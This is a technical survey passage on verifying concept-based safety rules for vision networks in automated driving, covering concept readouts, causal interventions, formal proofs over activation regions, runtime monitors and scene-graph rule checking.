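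*Control tasks*, which researchers use mostly on language models, test whether a concept model reads a concept from the activations or has memorised its training examples. To test a concept model for arms, an engineer could sort patches of photographs into several hundred groups by appearance and label each group "arm" or "not arm" by coin toss. A second concept model of the same design then learns these random labels from the same activations. If the real arm model is right for 90 per cent of new patches and the second model for 55 per cent, the real model's success depends mostly on how the detector organises its activations. A larger classifier that scored 92 per cent on the real labels and 88 per cent on the random ones would fail the test. The test does not show whether the later layers use the arm concept.

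For that, the engineer has to change the activations and run the rest of the network. One way is to remove the concept. If w is the list of weights in a linear concept model and a is the list of activations at one grid cell, the operation is

a′ = a − (w · a / w · w) w

which deletes the part of a that lies along w. Take a concept model with weights 1.5, −1 and 0.5 and constant −2, and a cell with activations 2, 0.5 and 1. The removal turns the activations into about 0.71, 1.36 and 0.57. The weighted sum is now zero, so the arm score drops from 0.73 to 0.12, which is the score that every other cell gets as well.

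After removing the arm direction, the engineer counts how many people the detector no longer finds, and compares that with the number it misses when a randomly chosen direction is removed instead. If it misses 40 of 200 half-hidden pedestrians in the first case and 38 in the second, the 40 misses are little evidence that it uses arms. A second control is to train a new arm model on the altered activations. If that model still finds the arms, the information survives elsewhere, and the detector may be using it even if it misses nobody. The removed direction can also carry other concepts, such as bare skin, and losing those may explain the missed pedestrians.

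The engineer can also set the concept to a chosen value, which is a *causal intervention* in the narrower sense. In the same example, subtracting w from the activations gives 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the arm score falls to 0.08. If lowering the score at a visible arm removes the person box, and raising it for an overlooked pedestrian makes a box appear, the detector responds to that direction as the limb rule describes. Random directions of the same length should have neither effect. The main worry is that the altered activations may be unlike any that a real picture produces, so the later layers may behave in ways they never would on the road. The choice of layer also matters, since Nicolson and colleagues got contradictory effects from different layers.

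Editing the photograph avoids unnatural activations, but earlier work cited by Dankworth and Schwalbe has shown that small changes to an input can disturb the concept readout itself.

Interventions sometimes work as intended. In the X-ray experiment, the independent bottleneck and the yardstick share the part that predicts severity, so comparing their errors shows the effect of replacing all ten predicted findings with the true ones. The replacement lowers the error from 0.44 to 0.16, so the findings influence this model's answer.

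In the models with a single finding, however, replacing the predicted value with the true one slightly increased the error for six of the ten findings, reduced it for two and made no difference for the other two. The predicted score can take intermediate values, which probably contain information about severity that the true value lacks. Leakage could make such corrections riskier in a joint model. If the later layers have learned to use information encoded in the decimals, replacing 0.91 with 1 removes that information along with the error.

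### What provable circuits prove

Experiments of this kind cover only the images and changes that somebody tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses proofs instead of samples to test *circuits*, parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour by themselves. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all activations outside it at constant values, running some images through it and comparing its outputs with those of the full network.

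The paper proves that the outputs agree for every input in a continuous set. If G is the full network, C the circuit and δ a small tolerance, the guarantee is

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where Z consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images. To check it, a verification program treats the network and a copy of the circuit as one combined network with a shared input, and bounds the difference between their outputs. A further guarantee concerns the activations outside the circuit. For each chosen image, these may take any values that inputs in Z could produce, and the circuit's output must still stay within δ of the network's.

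The experiments used image networks that are standard in verification research and much smaller than a modern pedestrian detector. Circuits that earlier methods had found by sampling could stop matching the full network after even tiny changes to an image.

Such a proof could be relevant to the limb rule. If the whole representation of the arm lay outside a circuit with both guarantees, the detector's output for that picture could hardly depend on it, within the range of values covered. But that range includes only slightly altered photographs, not the same street with the arm gone, so the proof doesn't show what would happen to the person box without the arm. A concept may also be spread over many filters, some inside the circuit and some outside. And a circuit's components aren't labelled, so somebody still has to establish what they represent.

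A toy example in the paper illustrates a problem that affects every removal test. Six components receive two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and its output is always x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. Removing v₂ alone changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, while removing v₂ and v₃ together does not change it. A test that removes only v₂ would therefore suggest that the network relies on x₁, even though x₁ never affects the network's answer.

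More than one set of components can produce the right output. Component v₁ does so by itself, and so do v₂ and v₄ without v₁. The paper therefore distinguishes four degrees of minimality. The weakest requires only that a circuit contain at least one component it can't do without, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit produce the right output. In between, a circuit may count as minimal if removing any single component breaks it, even if removing two at once would not. Stronger forms take more checks, and each check can be a proof that takes a lot of computation.

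### Concepts as combinations of inputs

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examine whether a network uses concepts by starting from its inputs. They define a concept as an *interaction*, a set of input parts that affects the output only when all of them are present, rather than as a named property. In the sentence "he is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

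To measure an interaction, they hide parts of the input and record the network's score v each time. For two parts, A and B, the effect is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

Suppose a network's score for "beginner" is 2.0 with both words, 0.3 with only "green", 0.4 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4. Larger sets have a similar formula, and the effects of all possible sets always add up to the network's score.

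That sum holds for any function, so it can't show that a network has learned concepts. Li and Zhang proposed four tests for this. A few interactions should account for most of the score, the same ones should recur across inputs of the same category, different networks trained on the same task should share them, and each should consistently count for or against a category.

Li and Zhang ran these tests on tables of data, images and three-dimensional shapes. Only about 20 to 80 interactions per input had more than 5 per cent of the strongest one's effect, while an input with ten parts has 1,024 possible sets of parts. In a network that recognises shapes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" in all five examples shown, while handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. Li and Zhang report that interactions transferred between inputs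 and between networks in most of their tasks. They also describe three extreme cases where transfer is unlikely, and say they cannot prove that it must happen.

This is evidence that trained networks respond to a limited number of recurring combinations, which is roughly what we would hope for if we want to describe their behaviour in rules. It doesn't show that the combinations match human concepts. The motorbike's parts had sensible names because people had divided the shape into parts beforehand, and few people would have thought of a combination in which a handle and a front wheel together lower the score for "motorbike".

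The method has an advantage in testing whether the network uses a concept, because it measures effects on the output directly and needs no access to the inner layers. For the pedestrian behind the parked car, an engineer could hide the head, the arm, the car and the kerb in every combination. If the car and the kerb had a large joint effect on the person score and the arm had none, the engineer would have identified the kerbside detector, regardless of its arm readout.

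## Can compliance be proved for all inputs?

Hiding parts of a photograph shows what a detector relies on in that one scene. A proof would also cover scenes that nobody has photographed, but it needs a formula for each concept in the rule. There is no formula for "arm" in terms of pixel values, so a verifier can use a concept model, which is a formula over the network's activations. The rule then relates two functions of the same activations, the concept model and the detector's output, and existing programs can try to prove it.

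### A rule about a bend in the road

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, published in 2020, Chih-Hong Cheng and three colleagues tried this on a network from Audi. The network takes in a camera image and returns the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. It is a backup for a conventional system that first finds objects and lane markings. The rule in their main example is that the network never suggests steering far to the left if the road bends strongly to the right.

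"Far to the left" is easy to formalise by setting limits on the few numbers that the network outputs. For "the road bends strongly to the right", people label whether each image shows such a bend. The engineers then train a classifier, a separate small neural network, to predict these labels from the activations of a layer close to the output of Audi's network, which stays unchanged. They train the classifier until it labels every training image correctly.

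Let h(x) be the activations that image x produces at the chosen layer, c the classifier and t the layers that remain between there and the output. The verifier searches for a list of activations a such that

c(a) = 1 and t(a) is far left.

The search leaves out the images and all the earlier layers. This is sound because every image x produces some list h(x), so if no possible list of numbers meets both conditions, no image can produce one that does. The verifier therefore only has to analyse the last few layers, which matters because the whole network may have millions of units.

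A search that finds a counterexample proves much less than one that finds none, because the counterexample may consist of activations that no image could produce. It very probably will if the verifier can use any numbers. Cheng and colleagues therefore confine the search to a region S. The proof remains sound as long as S contains the activations of every possible input. A program can calculate such a region by tracing the full range of pixel values through the layers, but that range includes pictures of pure noise. The counterexamples then correspond to images without textures, which experts reject as images no camera would ever record.

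### A region drawn around the training images

The alternative is to record which activations occur in practice. If an activation took values between −0.1 and 0.6 over all the training images, the verifier considers only that interval. Doing this for every activation in the layer gives a box, which is often too large because it allows each activation to take its most extreme value regardless of the others. In some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring activations.

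A toy layer with two activations, a₁ and a₂, shows why this helps. Suppose both ranged from 0 to 1 in training. The classifier reports a right-hand bend when a₁ exceeds 0.6, and the remaining layers compute a steering angle of 60a₂ − 40 degrees, where negative angles point left and "far left" means below −20. The box contains the point a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, which counts as a bend and gives −40 degrees, so the proof fails. But suppose a₂ − a₁ never fell below −0.2 in training. With that extra condition, a₂ must exceed 0.4 whenever a₁ exceeds 0.6, so the angle stays above −16 degrees and the rule holds throughout the region.

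However, the region no longer covers every possible input. A new image could produce activations outside it, and the proof would not apply to that image. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a runtime monitor, which compares the activations of each new image with the recorded limits and raises a warning if any of them falls outside. The proof then guarantees that, as long as the monitor raises no warning, the network doesn't suggest far left when the classifier reports a bend to the right. They recommend such a monitor even without a proof, because unusual activations near the output may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left its operating conditions.

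The amount of training data affects how often the monitor would interrupt normal driving. If new images come from the same source as n training images, the chance that a given activation falls outside its recorded range is at most 2/(n + 1). For a layer with 100 activations and 99 recorded differences, 10,000 training images would keep false warnings below about 4 per cent of new images. The true share could be far lower, but a car still needs a safe way to keep driving whenever the guarantee lapses. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often their monitor gave a warning.

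### What they could prove for Audi's network

The activations came from images of one stretch of the A9, a German motorway, taken in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that, for any activations within the resulting region, the network never suggests steering far left when the classifier labels the road as bending right.

Cheng and colleagues could not prove that Audi's network never suggests driving straight on in such a bend, which is the more likely mistake and also puts the car off the road. The toy layer fails in the same way. The point a₁ = 0.7, a₂ = 0.67 lies inside its region, counts as a bend and gives an angle of 0.2 degrees. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the main reason is a limitation of the network. The proof might also fail because the region still contains combinations of activations that no road produces. They don't present an image of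 a bend for which the network does suggest driving straight on, which would confirm that the network is at fault.

Even the successful proof may be less informative than it looks. Motorways seldom require a sharp left turn, so the network might never suggest one anywhere in the region, whether or not the road bends. The rule would then hold trivially, like the rule about acknowledgments in a system without requests, although here the condition would be irrelevant rather than never met. The verifier could check for this by running the search again without the classifier. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't depend on the classifier.

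For some properties, such as whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, the best classifier that Cheng and colleagues could train on the layers near the output did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network with a small output discards information it doesn't need on the way to that output. This network outputs the next point to drive to, and its calculation of that point may not depend on whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

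This is the clearest known case of a trained network lacking a concept that a safety rule might mention. Whether that matters for safety depends on what the network is supposed to do. If it only has to follow its lane, it may be right to ignore the lorry. If it should sometimes keep its distance, the missing information is the fault that a verifier ought to find, but the method can't express the rule that would expose it. In that case, Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for a counterexample by collecting more images or altering existing ones.

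### The bends that the classifier misses

The proof applies to images that the classifier marks as bends. To extend it to real bends, Cheng and colleagues assume *perfect generalisation*, meaning that a classifier that is right about every training image is also right about every other input. They present the method under this assumption, then examine what still holds without it. Perfect training results are weak evidence that a classifier will be right about other inputs, because a classifier with enough parameters can memorise its training images.

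Without the assumption, any input falls into one of four groups.

| | Road bends right | Road doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a bend | α | β |
| Classifier reports none | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The Greek letters are shares of all inputs. The proof covers the top row. The bottom right-hand group needs no proof, because the rule does not apply there. The proof does not cover the remaining group, the real bends that the classifier misses, whose share is γ. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on all the images used to train the classifier. An engineer can check this by running the network on those images.

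The figure 1 − γ can overstate how well the guarantee covers the inputs to which the rule applies. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images show a bend to the right and the classifier misses 10 of those. Then γ is 0.01, and the guarantee covers 99 per cent of all inputs but only 90 per cent of the bends. Of the 990 images it covers, 900 show no such bend and would satisfy the rule under any network. If only 10 in every 1,000 images show a bend and the classifier misses all of them, γ is still 0.01 and the guarantee still holds with 99 per cent probability, but it covers none of the bends.

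The more useful number is the share of real bends that the classifier misses, γ/(α + γ), which is 10 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. Estimating it requires a labelled sample with enough bends. The estimate also applies only to roads like those in the sample, so a sample from the A9, which has few hairpins, would not support an estimate for roads with many.

False alarms (the β group) don't undermine the guarantee, but they make it harder to prove. If the classifier mistakes some left-hand bends for right-hand ones, the proof fails because the network correctly steers left there. An engineer can reduce the number of missed bends by making the classifier report right-hand bends more readily, but this produces more false alarms. If the classifier reports a right-hand bend for every input, γ drops to zero, but the verifier then has to prove that the network never steers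 far left, a property no useful driving network should have.

The tenth of bends that the classifier misses is also unlikely to be random, because the classifier and the network's last layers share activations and can fail on the same inputs, as the limb readout and the person box can. If spray from a lorry makes a bend look like a straight road, the monitor may not react, because activations typical of a straight road lie well inside the region. The method proves internal consistency for every input in the region, but factual compliance depends on the classifier.

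### Rules written in words

Cheng and colleagues needed labelled images for every condition. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, took the concepts from captions. They defined a small specification language, Con_spec, with two kinds of basic statement. One says which class the network predicts. The other compares two concepts, so that "wheels > ears" means that wheels are more strongly present in an image than ears. With "and", "or" and "not", these combine into rules such as

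predict(truck) → wheels > ears

Under another predicate, hasCon, a concept counts as present if it ranks above a list of other concepts. One can then write the rule that an image with metal and wheels but no ears must be classified as "truck" or "car".

Mangal and colleagues measure how strongly a picture shows a concept using CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and text into lists of 512 numbers and was trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. For "metallic", they fed CLIP captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object" and averaged the resulting lists. Each list can be treated as a direction in space, and a picture's metallic score is higher the more closely its direction matches that of the average.

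The network under examination was a different one, an image classifier called ResNet18, whose activations mean nothing to CLIP. To connect the two, they ran the same images through both and fitted a map that turns ResNet18's activations a into an approximation of CLIP's numbers:

r(a) = Ma + d

where M is a table of weights and d a list of constants. On test images the map accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's numbers. Whether "wheels > ears" holds for an image then depends on the sign of

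u · (Ma + d)

where u is the difference between the directions for wheels and ears, each scaled to length 1. This is again a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so the method amounts to a linear concept model that needs no labelled examples. Its weights depend on captions and on how well the map fits.

Mangal and colleagues prove that checking a rule of this kind for the whole network, over a given set of images, is equivalent to checking it for the layers after a chosen one, over the activations those images produce there. They chose the last possible layer, which leaves only a single linear layer to check, with 512 inputs and 10 outputs. The proof therefore covers 5,130 of the network's parameters, without analysing the millions before them. All the conditions are linear, and a standard solver checked each rule within a few seconds.

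### Trucks, cars and small regions

They tested the method on RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, such as truck, ship and frog, with labels for 18 attributes. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training images had it. Trucks, for example, had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gave 72 rules of the form "relevant > irrelevant". The ten classes together gave 522 rules.

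Before attempting any proofs, the researchers counted how often the comparisons came out as expected on test images. They mostly did for trucks and cars, but comparisons involving "text" often failed for trucks. The researchers then tried to prove only rules that had held for more than 95 per cent of the training images.

As with the motorway images, the result depended on the region. A box around the activations of all images that ResNet18 had classified as trucks contained violations of the rules. The violations were smaller in a box around only the correctly classified images. Using separate boxes for 11 groups of trucks with similar activation patterns reduced the violations further, and different groups satisfied different rules. Two of these boxes contained no violations, but each covered only a single image's activations. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the rules hold only in small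 regions, much as robustness proofs hold only around single images, and that many violations came from points in the boxes that correspond to no real image. A few thousand photographs can cover only a small part of a 512-dimensional box, which leaves much room for such points.

The rules are also fairly weak. "Wheels > ears" only ranks one concept above another, so it can hold for a picture that contains neither. A truck photographed with its wheels hidden may satisfy it because nothing in the picture resembles an ear. Mangal and colleagues regard such a rule as a formal explanation that the network labels a picture "truck" for the right reasons. Strictly, though, a proof would show only that the label is consistent with the network's internal ranking of the concepts, not that the ranking produced the label.

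One of their examples shows a more serious limit. ResNet18 classified a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph itself correctly, but it also output "ship" when given ResNet18's activations through the map. Rules about ships would probably hold for this picture, because both ResNet18's answer and the concepts read from its activations were those of a ship.

Dankworth and Schwalbe object that the method takes all its concepts from one layer, although simple visual properties may be clearest in earlier layers and fade in later ones. This objection is consistent with the results on Audi's network, where some classifiers performed at about chance. Mangal and colleagues also take their concepts from a layer just as close to the output.

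Six of the seven researchers continued the work without proofs in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025). The team evaluated all the pairwise comparisons for each image and recorded how often each comparison held among correctly and incorrectly classified images. At run time, their program compares a new image's pattern with both records and flags the image if its pattern is closer to that of the misclassified images. The program identified about 80 per cent of cases correctly, both for ordinary mistakes and for images altered to fool the network.

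That accuracy still produces many false alarms when the network is usually right. The ResNet18 that Mangal and colleagues tested was wrong about 3.3 per cent of the time. If the 80 per cent accuracy held equally for the network's right and wrong answers, 10,000 images would produce about 260 correct alarms and 1,930 false ones.

Hu and colleagues also estimated where errors arise. They attributed an error to the early part of the network if CLIP, given that part's activations through the map, chose a different class from the one it chose for the original image. They attributed all other errors to the final layer. By this test, about 40 per cent of ordinary errors and 90 per cent of errors on altered images arose before the final layer. A proof about the final layer alone assumes the activations are correct, so it does little to rule out these errors.

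### Searching for a broken rule

When no proof succeeds, a verifier can look for counterexamples instead. Programs that search for small changes to a picture usually aim for a different answer, for instance a stop sign that the network no longer recognises. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose aiming for a broken rule, such as

red ∧ octagonal → stop sign

To break the rule, a changed picture must make the network miss the stop sign while the concept models still classify it as red and octagonal. Existing tools can search for such a picture by trying to lower the rule's fuzzy truth value.

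Suppose the readouts for a picture of a stop sign are 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, and the network's score for "stop sign" is 0.95. In product logic, the condition has the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the rule has the value 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.96. A change that lowers only the stop-sign score to 0.1 lowers the rule's value to 0.35. If the same change also lowers the octagon readout to 0.1, the rule's value falls only to 0.92, because the condition's value is now 0.09.

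Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that every output that breaks the rule also counts as a success for an ordinary attack. This is because an ordinary attack requires only "not a stop sign", while an attack on the rule requires "red, octagonal and not a stop sign". The same holds for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. An ordinary attack is the special case of an attack on a rule in which the rule has no condition.

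From this they hypothesize that the search will take less computation in practice and that the pictures it finds will be especially useful for retraining. They plan to test both hypotheses on handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday photographs. They also expect that disturbing a concept readout will often be easier than breaking the logic that connects it to the answer.

A smaller set of failures isn't necessarily easier to search. If 100 of 10,000 possible changes hide the stop sign, and only 5 of those break the rule by leaving the octagon readout intact, a random search needs about 100 attempts on average to find a change that hides the sign and 2,000 to find one that breaks the rule. The smallest change that breaks the rule is also at least as large as the smallest change that hides the sign. A search guided by the rule's truth value will do better than chance, but so will an ordinary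 attack guided by the stop-sign score.

The extra condition may help more with proofs. In the layer where a linear concept model detects "octagonal", the activations it classifies as octagonal lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a verifier can discard everything on the other side before working backwards through the network. Dankworth and Schwalbe outline such a procedure and expect it to save time. But the remaining region can split into many pieces at each layer, and they haven't measured whether the procedure still saves time overall.

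A claim that is easier to prove may also be less useful. The smaller set excludes only the changes that hide both the sign and its shape. Those changes satisfy the rule only because its condition is not met, and a car that encounters one still drives past a stop sign.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

All these proofs depend on programs that can analyse the layers in question. Most modern networks contain *ReLU units*, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with 0. A unit is easy to handle if its input is always positive or always negative within the region. If the input can be either, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases, and 30 such units allow more than a billion combinations. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *NNV3*, a paper on the latest version of a widely used verifier, that this exponential growth can make exact analysis intractable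 for large networks.

Judging by the problems set at the field's annual competition, researchers now try to verify networks of very different sizes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, for everyday photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
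| ResNets, for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 or 9,408 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |

These are the sizes of the networks the tools were given, and the tools may not have solved every problem. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state. The two vision transformers, which their proposers deliberately shrank, have only two or three layers and classify just 60 and 62 per cent of test images correctly. The task for these is to show that the answer stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255. The traffic-sign problems are of the same kind, and none includes a condition about a shape such as an octagon.

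Even tiny networks can be hard to verify. Tumlin and colleagues ran their exact method on 40 problems from ACAS Xu, with a limit of 15 minutes each. It proved 17, found counterexamples for 6 and ran out of time on 17. A faster method that uses approximate regions decided 25 of the 40, taking less than a second on average. Their tool came fifth of thirteen in the competition, so stronger ones exist, but a pedestrian detector has thousands of times as many inputs as ACAS Xu.

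For larger networks, Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical mode, which they tried on TinyYOLO, a small object detector. It draws 9,230 random inputs from the permitted range to estimate a set of outputs. They can then say with at least 99.9 per cent confidence that another random input has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of producing an output in that set. All three properties they tested passed, each in about two minutes. This is much weaker than a proof, because the set can omit some outputs. It is weakest against deliberate attacks, because random sampling will hardly ever hit a change carefully designed to fool a network.

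The verifiers can also be wrong. A bug led one tool in the competition to submit invalid counterexamples. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect verdict and award 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A property that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the car's computer.

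Advances in formal verification are making rules about concepts easier to state. The competition's new specification format allows one property to refer to several networks, so an engineer could use it to link a detector with a concept model or with a separately trained network that recognises arms. The analysis would still have to handle both networks at once.

Attaching the concept model near the output, as Cheng and colleagues and Mangal and colleagues did, keeps the proof small. But it would miss the failure of the torso-bound detector, which loses the pedestrian's arm on the way to the output. The concept model would find no arm, so the limb rule would hold vacuously. Catching the failure requires attaching the concept model to an earlier layer, where the arm is still represented, and analysing all the layers that follow. For a full-sized detector, that is a far larger problem than analysing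 a single linear layer.

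## Can rules be checked without looking inside the network?

The proofs about Audi's network derived the predicate "the road bends right" from the network's own activations. A verifier can also get a missing predicate from people's labels, a simulator or a second network. If one of these other sources works for a rule, checking that rule doesn't require the network's internal concepts.

### Rules about labels

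Schwalbe and colleagues trained their concept models on photographs with marked joints, but a tester could also use the marks directly to count the visible arms that lie outside every person box. This would measure factual compliance on those photographs without readout errors.

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) used much richer labels in *ROAD-R*. Their dataset has 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, and every marked box has some of 41 labels for who is there, what they are doing and where. They wrote 243 rules about these labels, keeping only rules that held for every labelled box. Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels, such as a traffic light that is both red and green or, in an example from *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a traffic light that turns left. Others list possibilities, such as that anything crossing must be a pedestrian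 or a cyclist. The team left out the rule "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so.

Six video networks were then trained to predict the labels. A label counted as predicted if its score exceeded a threshold. At every threshold tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule.

That figure is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the breaches probably came from boxes to which the network assigned too few labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, that every box must contain an agent and that every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Most of the networks' predictions broke about two rules. The share that broke a rule also rose to 99 per cent at the highest threshold, where the fewest labels remain, whereas contradictory labels would become rarer as the threshold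 rises. However, all six networks sometimes labelled a light as both red and green.

The check compares a network's output labels with one another instead of using concept readouts, so it tests internal consistency. It is also a poor guide to accuracy, since one of the more accurate networks broke more rules than the least accurate one. To test factual compliance, a tester would select the boxes that people had labelled "crossing" and count how often the network reported a pedestrian or a cyclist there.

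### Changing the output until it complies

Since these rules concern only outputs, engineers can enforce them by correcting the outputs. Giunchiglia and colleagues gave each prediction to a solver, a program that finds the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty that satisfies all 243 rules. This took a few milliseconds at most and guaranteed that the corrected predictions broke no rules.

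The price of each change matters. When every change cost the same, accuracy fell slightly for all six networks. It did not fall when the price depended on how reliable the network was for that label. In the best version of this scheme, changing a label costs

AP × o if the network predicted the label, and AP × (1 − o) if it didn't,

where o is the label's score and AP is the network's average precision for that label, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

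Correcting an output to satisfy a rule can hide a mistake, as the limb rule shows. Suppose a detector gives "arm" a score of 0.6 and "person" a score of 0.2, and its average precision is 0.3 for arms and 0.8 for people. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports an arm but no person, which breaks the rule. The penalty is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for deleting the arm and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for adding a person, so the solver deletes the arm. The output now satisfies the rule, but only because it no longer reports an arm. The pedestrian is still missing, and the correction has removed the only sign of the mistake.

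Guaranteeing that the best of the six networks obeyed these rules made almost no difference to its accuracy. Before correction, it scored 30.78 out of 100 and broke rules in at least 92 per cent of its predictions. Correcting its outputs eliminated the violations but left the score unchanged. Adding a penalty for broken rules during training raised the score to 31.78 without significantly reducing the violations, and combining the two methods gave a score of 31.81.

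### Scenes whose facts are known

In a simulator, the description of the scene determines whether "there is an arm here" is true, as Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2018. Their group has since developed Scenic, a programming language for describing a range of scenes, such as a parked car with a pedestrian standing between half a metre and two metres behind it at a random time of day. They also developed VerifAI, a toolkit that runs a system on such scenes and searches for ones in which the system breaks a formal requirement.

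Testing in a simulator checks factual compliance in the simulated world. It can also show that the kerbside detector depends on kerbs, because a tester can render the same pedestrian with and without a kerb. But the results cover only the scenes tested, and a detector may respond differently to rendered sleeves than to real ones.

Even with exact facts about a scene, a program that checks rules needs a definition of each term, and that definition can be wrong. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, in *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), checked driving rules on recorded scenarios from the CARLA driving simulator, in which they expected every vehicle to behave correctly. In one scenario, their program reported three times that another car had failed to wait its turn at a junction. Each time, the flagged car had stopped several metres short of the line, so the program didn't count it as having arrived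 and taken its place in the order. The program had the exact position of every vehicle, but its definition of "at the junction" was too narrow.

### Driving rules on a scene graph

*The SGSM framework* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) describes a runtime monitor that works on a *scene graph*, a diagram in which each vehicle, lane and traffic light is a point and each relation between them is a labelled arrow, such as "is in" or "controls". Like Schwalbe's work, it addresses the gap between rules and camera images, but it bridges that gap with the scene graph, without using the driving system's inner layers.

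The rules came from Virginia's driving code. Of its 207 sections, 114 apply to autonomous vehicles, and the 2025 version of the monitor's language can express 110 of them. The previous version could express 87, because it could not keep track of which vehicle was which. For example, one rule forbids following another vehicle too closely. A car that is briefly too close to a van, changes lanes and is then briefly too close to a different car has not followed either one. The previous version could only express "too close to something at two moments in a row", so the monitor would have raised a false alarm. The 2025 version can specify that the vehicle must be the same at both moments.

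*Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of the monitor on three driving systems in CARLA and found that they violated 71 per cent of the properties during at least one test. The 2025 version detected more than 40 violations of the richer rules by three systems in 30 test drives, 34 of them failures to give way at a junction. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) applies the idea to spatial properties of automated driving functions.

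The 2025 experiments took their scene graphs from the simulator's own records. A real car has no such records, so it needs a second perception system to build the graph. In *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues measured the drawbacks of relying on one. They built the graph with UniAD, a neural network that finds objects and lanes in images from several cameras. When a rule's condition held in the graph, their monitor compared the driving system's command with what the rule required. For example, if a stop sign was within 10 metres and the car was still moving, the car had to brake. The monitor replaced any command that broke a rule with the nearest permitted one.

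Three driving systems were tested on ten simulated routes, five times each, with the simulator's facts and, separately, with graphs from UniAD. The table gives the average infraction scores.

| System and infraction | No monitor | Monitor with simulator's facts | Monitor with UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, stop signs | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Interfuser, red lights | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Pylot, stop signs | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
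| Pylot, red lights | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

On stop signs, the second network gave TCP about nine tenths of the improvement that perfect facts did. Retraining TCP to respect the rules did far worse, lowering the score only to 0.94, and it requires access to TCP's weights. On red lights, the second network gave Interfuser no improvement. Toledo and colleagues suspect that UniAD detects distant traffic lights poorly, which would explain the weak result for Pylot's red lights and may explain Interfuser's too. Pylot still ran many red lights when the monitor had perfect facts, so the remaining fault lies in the rules or the correction.

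The corrected command always satisfies the rules whose conditions hold in UniAD's graph of the road. This guarantees that it obeys those rules on the actual road only when the graph is accurate, and errors can do harm. TCP's score for collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.10 to 0.22 with UniAD's graphs. Toledo and colleagues attribute the rise to having chosen few rules against collisions, but the same rules lowered the score to 0.04 when used with the simulator's facts, so perception errors are a more likely cause. The scores varied so much between runs that the rise might also be due to chance.

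### A second network in the specification

A second network can also supply a predicate for a proof. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call such a network a *specification network*. Suppose f turns camera images into driving commands and g is trained only to recognise stop signs. The rule becomes

g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate

for every image x. A verification program converts both networks into one large formula and searches for an image that breaks the rule. If none exists, it has a proof.

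Unlike the classifier in the proofs about Audi's network, g takes the image as input. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, so that the two don't make the same systematic errors. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks as a common standard.

The tests used very small networks. One group of networks classified traffic signs in 16-by-16-pixel pictures. These networks had three inner layers of 12 units each, and their specification networks had three inner layers of five units each. The team trained each pair of networks five times. Every time, for each of ten kinds of sign, the program proved that whenever the specification network recognised the sign, the network under examination did too. For handwritten digits, the same kind of rule failed every time, except in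 one case where the program ran out of time.

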